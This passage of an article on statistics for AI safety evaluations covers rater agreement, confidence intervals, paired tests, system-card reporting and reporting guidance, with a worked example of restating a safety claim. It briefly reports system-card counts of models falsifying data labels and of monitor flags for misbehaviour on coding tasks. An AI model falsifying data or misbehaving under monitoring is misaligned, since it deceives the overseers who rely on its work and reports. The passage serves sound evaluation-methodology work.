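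Unanimity among a few raters is weaker evidence than it looks. If raters chose between two models at random, three raters would all choose the same one 25% of the time, and five would do so 6% of the time.

A mixed-effects model can include raters and items in one analysis. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes advice with three raters per response, includes a random intercept for each rater and each case. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) does the same for raters and conversations when it compares a chatbot with and without a safety layer. A random intercept accounts for a rater's general strictness, but not for a tendency to favour one of the two systems. Accounting for that tendency also requires a term that lets the gap between the systems vary by rater, and three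 raters give only a rough estimate of this variation.

With more raters, the team can give each one fewer items, as in the example with 30 raters. Each person should label both models' answers to the same prompts, so that differences in strictness still cancel. If only three specialists are available, having them label more answers won't remove the uncertainty that comes from using so few raters. Dorner and Hardt suggest first collecting several labels on a small sample, then using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of raters before labelling the full set.

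## What published evaluations report, and what a report should contain

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining articles and kept 445. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, so the 16.0% figure describes general practice more than safety evaluations.

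Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers, and their average Brennan-Prediger kappa over 30 questions was 0.524. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as the prevalence-adjusted kappa, so 0.524 means that the reviewers gave the same answer for 76% of papers. If they agreed no better on the question about statistics, a second reviewer might have put the share anywhere from 8% to 40%. They probably did agree better on it, because checking whether a paper contains a confidence interval takes less judgement than some of the other questions, such as whether a benchmark's definition of its subject is contested.

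Many papers also don't report agreement between raters. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers, mostly on evaluating AI agents, and counted 26 (47%) without any agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Based on Caban's table, the count should be 31 (56%), because another five papers give only raw percentage agreement.

Neither percentage describes the field as a whole, because Caban picked the papers to fill nine categories, including benchmarks that use the wrong agreement measure and failures of agreement in safety-critical work. Some of the 26 papers also had no raters to compare. SWE-bench, for example, scores a coding agent by running tests on its code. Caban still counts this as a gap, reasonably, because a fixed rule can also misjudge answers. In a comparison that Caban cites, a grader that searched for set phrases had a kappa of only 0.049 with each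 of two human raters. Kappa was 0.567 for a single AI judge, 0.432 for a panel of three AI judges, and 0.835 between the two human raters.

Caban coded all 55 papers and then had three AI models code them independently. Krippendorff's alpha among the four raters was 0.834 on which agreement statistic, if any, a paper reports. It was 0.536 on whether the paper had used a suitable one and 0.371 on how the paper had organised its raters. Alpha between Caban and one of the models, Qwen, was 0.029 on that last question. On three of the four questions, 8% to 10% of the quotations the models offered as evidence did not appear in the papers.

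The count of missing statistics is therefore fairly well supported. Caban's wider claim, that about 80% of the papers use agreement measures wrongly, incompletely or not at all, is much less well supported. Caban reports that the four raters' estimates of that share ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Their agreement on it is below 0.67, the lowest alpha Caban accepts for any purpose.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and audited them with software. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. This is a low standard, because a result could pass without reporting the number of prompts, an uncertainty interval or any check on the judge.

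For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of this gap may arise because the software gathers results from evaluation tools, public leaderboards and contributions, so a temperature that a developer gave only in the text of a system card would probably count as missing.

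The audit also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation filled in, or about 3 of 28 fields, but this result depends even more on the audit's method. The software takes much of this documentation from standard summaries called benchmark cards, and it had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had no matching card, and it may be well documented elsewhere.

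Published results came from only one party for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. That party was seldom the developer, particularly on safety benchmarks, where developer-only reporting accounted for 0.8%, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. The usual problem is therefore that nobody has repeated the test. Where several organisations had published results on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Differences in settings could explain many of these gaps, but the 5% threshold does not account for chance, and a difference of two answers on a 30-question test is enough to exceed it.

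### What system cards let a reader work out

Large developers' system cards report some results in enough detail for a reader to calculate the uncertainty, but not others. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the number of failures and runs for Apollo Research's test of falsified data labels. Astra failed in 17 of 10,000 runs (Wilson interval 0.11% to 0.27%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100 (27% to 46%). The intervals are far enough apart that the difference is clear despite Sol's much smaller sample.

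The card reports 34 monitor flags for Astra and 73 for Sol on the same number of simulated coding tasks. If the flags are independent, Astra's rate is between 31% and 70% of Sol's, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The counts cannot show whether the monitor detects both models' misbehaviour equally well.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.6 Flash doesn't give the number of prompts, so the 1.35-point fall it reports in text safety violations could be noise or a real improvement. The card mentions that humans reviewed flagged answers, which can find false alarms but not unsafe answers that the automated system missed.

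In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses error bars to judge the small fall in Mythos's net accuracy. If each bar covers only one model's score, a paired interval for the difference would be a better guide.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with others on a test of writing software exploits. One sentence in the chart's caption identifies the error bars as 95% confidence intervals, so readers know what the bars represent.

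### What the guidance asks for

Most guidance on reporting is voluntary, and some of it is unfinished. NIST released AI 800-2, its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. It has apparently not published a final version, and guidance from other governments still cited the draft in July. On November 24, NIST released another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The comment period for that draft runs until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence.

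Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's recommendations for reporting results. The draft recommends that evaluators account for variation from both the model's changing answers and the choice of test items. NIST's statistical report AI 800-3 shows how to separate the two. The draft also recommends that evaluators consider publishing the result for every item as well as the overall score, and that they qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

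The draft treats the number of runs per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task. They point out that two agents can have the same success rate when one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. A developer can fix or avoid the first agent's weak spots, but can't predict where the second will fail. This is a good reason to publish how much each item's results vary, but a weaker one for spending most of a budget on extra runs when the aim is to estimate an overall unsafe rate, because new prompts usually make that estimate more precise than repeats do.

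In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes further on human labels, telling evaluators to check AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. It also asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals; several runs per item; and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of items. It says only that evaluators "may also consider" agreement between raters when they use several judges.

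The network's guidance does not cover adversarial testing (including automated tests of refusals), tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. Measuring model A's unsafe rate is outside its scope because it involves the first two, and deciding whether model B is really safer is outside its scope because it requires interpretation. The statistical advice still applies to such tests, since the standard error of a proportion is calculated the same way whatever the prompts are about.

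Some of the network's advice needs adjusting for small tests. Evaluators often refine their prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for this and computing the published score only on the untouched 20% to 30%. With 200 prompts, that would leave 40 to 60 for the score. At 50 prompts and an unsafe rate of 12%, the standard error is 4.6 points, nearly as large as the gain the developer wants to show. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

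ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also proposes that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, the prompt and version of any AI judge, the instructions they gave to human raters, and how extensively people audited the automated scores. It does not propose reporting how well the raters agreed, using kappa or any other measure.

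ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%, and another that answers 87 correctly. It warns that because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That conclusion is right for these scores, but overlapping intervals are a poor reason for it. Even if the second model correctly answered all 83 questions that the first did and four more, the exact McNemar test would give p = 0.125.

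Evaluators can also follow a reporting standard such as STREAM, which covers how developers describe evaluations in model reports and started with tests for chemical and biological dangers. Ghosh and colleagues compared 15 earlier schemes and classed STREAM as a partial reporting framework that sets no format for data from individual runs. A developer could therefore follow it without publishing the item-level results that others need to recalculate a comparison.

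The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a binding requirement. The network notes that the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result follows from the test itself and not from a flaw in it, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them.

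### Nine things to report

The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a claimed gain in safety, and the error that each item helps to expose.

| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| The number of prompts, where they came from, and which are variants of one request | An interval that treats 40 requests as 200, or a claim about attacks that the test left out |
| Each model's version, system prompt, filters and sampling settings | A filter's effect mistaken for a safer model |
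| Counts as well as percentages, with the rules for refusals, empty answers and repeated attempts | A rate over many attempts compared with a rate over one |
| For two models, the number of prompts that both failed, only one failed and neither failed | A real difference dismissed because two intervals overlap |
| An interval, its level, and whether it covers new prompts or only new runs | Chance mistaken for a gain |
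| The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with the number of human labels behind them | False alarms that inflate a rate, or uneven errors that reverse a ranking |
| The number of raters and the full table of their labels | High overall agreement that hides disagreement about the rare unsafe answers |
| Every comparison made, and how the developer chose the version it tested | A lucky category or a lucky checkpoint |
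| Each model's refusals of harmless requests | A lower unsafe rate that comes from refusing more of everything |

The table deliberately omits an agreement threshold because alpha falls as unsafe answers become rarer, even if the raters are just as accurate. A fixed minimum would therefore be harder to meet for safer models. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model is released. Model A's raters, at 0.65, would fall short of both. Readers who have the table of labels can apply whatever standard suits the decision.

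### The developer's claim, rewritten

The developer's original claim was that model B's unsafe rate is 5 percentage points lower than model A's. To write it out in full, the developer needs some details that the example has not yet supplied. Suppose that rater 1 also labelled model B's answers, calling 17 unsafe, 11 of which rater 2 had called unsafe too. Suppose also that the developer tested both models on 200 harmless requests. The results paragraph could then read:

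> Model B gave unsafe answers to 14 of 200 prompts (7%) and model A to 24 (12%), a difference of 5 percentage points (95% paired interval 1.1 to 8.9, exact McNemar p = 0.02). Both models failed on 11 prompts, only A on 13, only B on 3, and neither on 173. The prompts are 200 separate requests for dangerous or illegal help, in plain English and without disguise. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 1, with no system prompt or filter, and no answer was empty. Refusals counted as safe. The rates come from one trained rater, who did not know which model wrote each answer. A second rater, working independently, called 14% of A's answers and 8.5% of B's unsafe. The two raters agreed on 92% of A's answers (kappa 0.65, 95% interval 0.49 to 0.81) and 95.5% of B's (kappa 0.69, 0.49 to 0.88). When one called an answer unsafe, the other did so 69% of the time for A and 71% for B. No AI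 judge took part. The developer chose model B before running this test and planned no other comparison. On 200 harmless requests, A refused 6 and B refused 8, an increase of 1 point (−1.4 to 3.4). The intervals allow for the choice of prompts and variation between runs, but not the choice of raters.

A full report would add the complete tables of labels. The developer could write in a headline or summary table that model B gave fewer unsafe answers to 200 plain requests (7% against 12%), and that the true reduction on similar requests is probably between 1 and 9 percentage points.

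The details can change the conclusion. If the 200 prompts were 40 requests in five wordings each, and the differences between the models were correlated at 0.5 within each request, the interval would widen to between −1.7 and 11.7 points. The two rates would still be 12% and 7%, but the test would no longer show which model is safer. The second rater's labels are reassuring because they give a similar gap of 5.5 points. If that rater had found no gap, the developer would have had to resolve the disagreement between the raters before announcing an improvement.

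The developer can report that it found no clear rise in refusals of harmless requests, but not that it ruled one out. Model B's refusal rate on these requests might be 3.4 percentage points higher, enough to annoy many users, and the interval is rough because the models differed on only six requests.

### Cost, secrecy and false precision

The first objection to reporting all nine items is the cost. The network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have tight budgets but doesn't say what they should prioritize. Extra human labels and extra runs are expensive, but most of the items add little cost, because anyone who has run the test already has the counts, the settings and the list of prompts each model failed, and can calculate the interval in a minute.

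If the budget is too small for people to check every answer, they can check a well-chosen sample. Suppose an AI judge has labelled 400 answers and flagged 38 as unsafe, and the budget allows 100 human labels. People could check all 38 flagged answers and a random 62 of the other 362. The evaluator would have to count each unsafe answer among those 62 as about six, because the 62 represent all 362. If people found none, as many as 15 of the 362 could still be unsafe, so the check would be weak evidence that the judge had missed nothing. It would still be better than checking only the flagged answers, which gives no information about missed ones.

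A stronger objection to publication is that prompts about weapons and successful jailbreaks can help attackers, and that developers can train their models on published test sets. ISED recommends three levels of disclosure. The public would get a description of the data and perhaps some artificial examples. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, could see more under suitable controls. The model's developer could see the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities.

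Hardly any of the statistical information has to be secret. A developer can publish a file with one row per prompt, containing a code for the prompt, a code for the request it is a variant of, and each rater's labels for each model. Readers could then recalculate the rates, the paired interval, the correction for clusters, and kappa without seeing the prompts. If a breakdown by topic would show attackers where a model is weakest, the developer can leave the topics out of the public version.

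Such a file can't show whether the prompts are dangerous or the labels sensible, so someone outside the company needs to read a sample of both. The Princeton University researchers consider transcripts essential for judging an agent's safety, because an agent can break a rule on the way to a correct result. But a transcript of a successful attack also shows readers how to repeat it. Giving transcripts to a trusted reviewer and item-level results to everyone would largely address both concerns, provided the reviewer can publish criticism.

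Keeping some prompts secret also helps detect whether a model was trained on the test. ISED suggests holding back a large part of the data and comparing a model's results on the secret and public parts. If model B gave unsafe answers to 3% of the public prompts and 9% of the secret ones, and the two sets were equally hard, the developer should suspect that training on the public set lowered the 3% figure.

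The hardest objection to answer is that these statistics make results look more precise than they are. If people can't agree on what counts as harmful, an interval of 1.1 to 8.9 points may distract readers from that disagreement. Bean and colleagues offer some support for this objection. Among the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the paper gives "harmlessness" as an example of a contested idea. Only 17.1% of all the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, although the usual interval treats items as random draws.

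But leaving out the interval does not make a definition less contested. Statistical work also doesn't seem to be why benchmark authors neglect validity. In the same review, 53.4% of articles gave some evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to, more than three times the share that used uncertainty estimates or tests. Some of that evidence was weak, such as an author's suggestion that a design captures users' intentions better. The objection is a good reason to state next to the interval what it doesn't cover, as the rewritten paragraph does for the choice of raters.

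Combining validity and reliability in one number makes the problem worse. Caban multiplies separate scores for the tasks, the simulated users and the judgements to get a rough upper limit on an agent evaluation's validity. Scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would give 0.42. Caban offers this as a heuristic, without claiming a proof. The third score is an agreement coefficient such as alpha, which can be as low as 0.16 for a very safe model even when raters agree on 92% of its answers. The formula would then cap the evaluation's validity at 0.16, however good its tasks were.

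A developer can show more by also reporting the result under a second reasonable definition of "unsafe". Suppose that 12 of model A's 24 unsafe answers, but only 1 of model B's 14, name a drug only to warn about it. If warnings count as safe, A's rate becomes 6% and B's 6.5%, and the gain disappears. The interval of 1.1 to 8.9 points would not reveal this, because it is calculated from labels that use the first definition.
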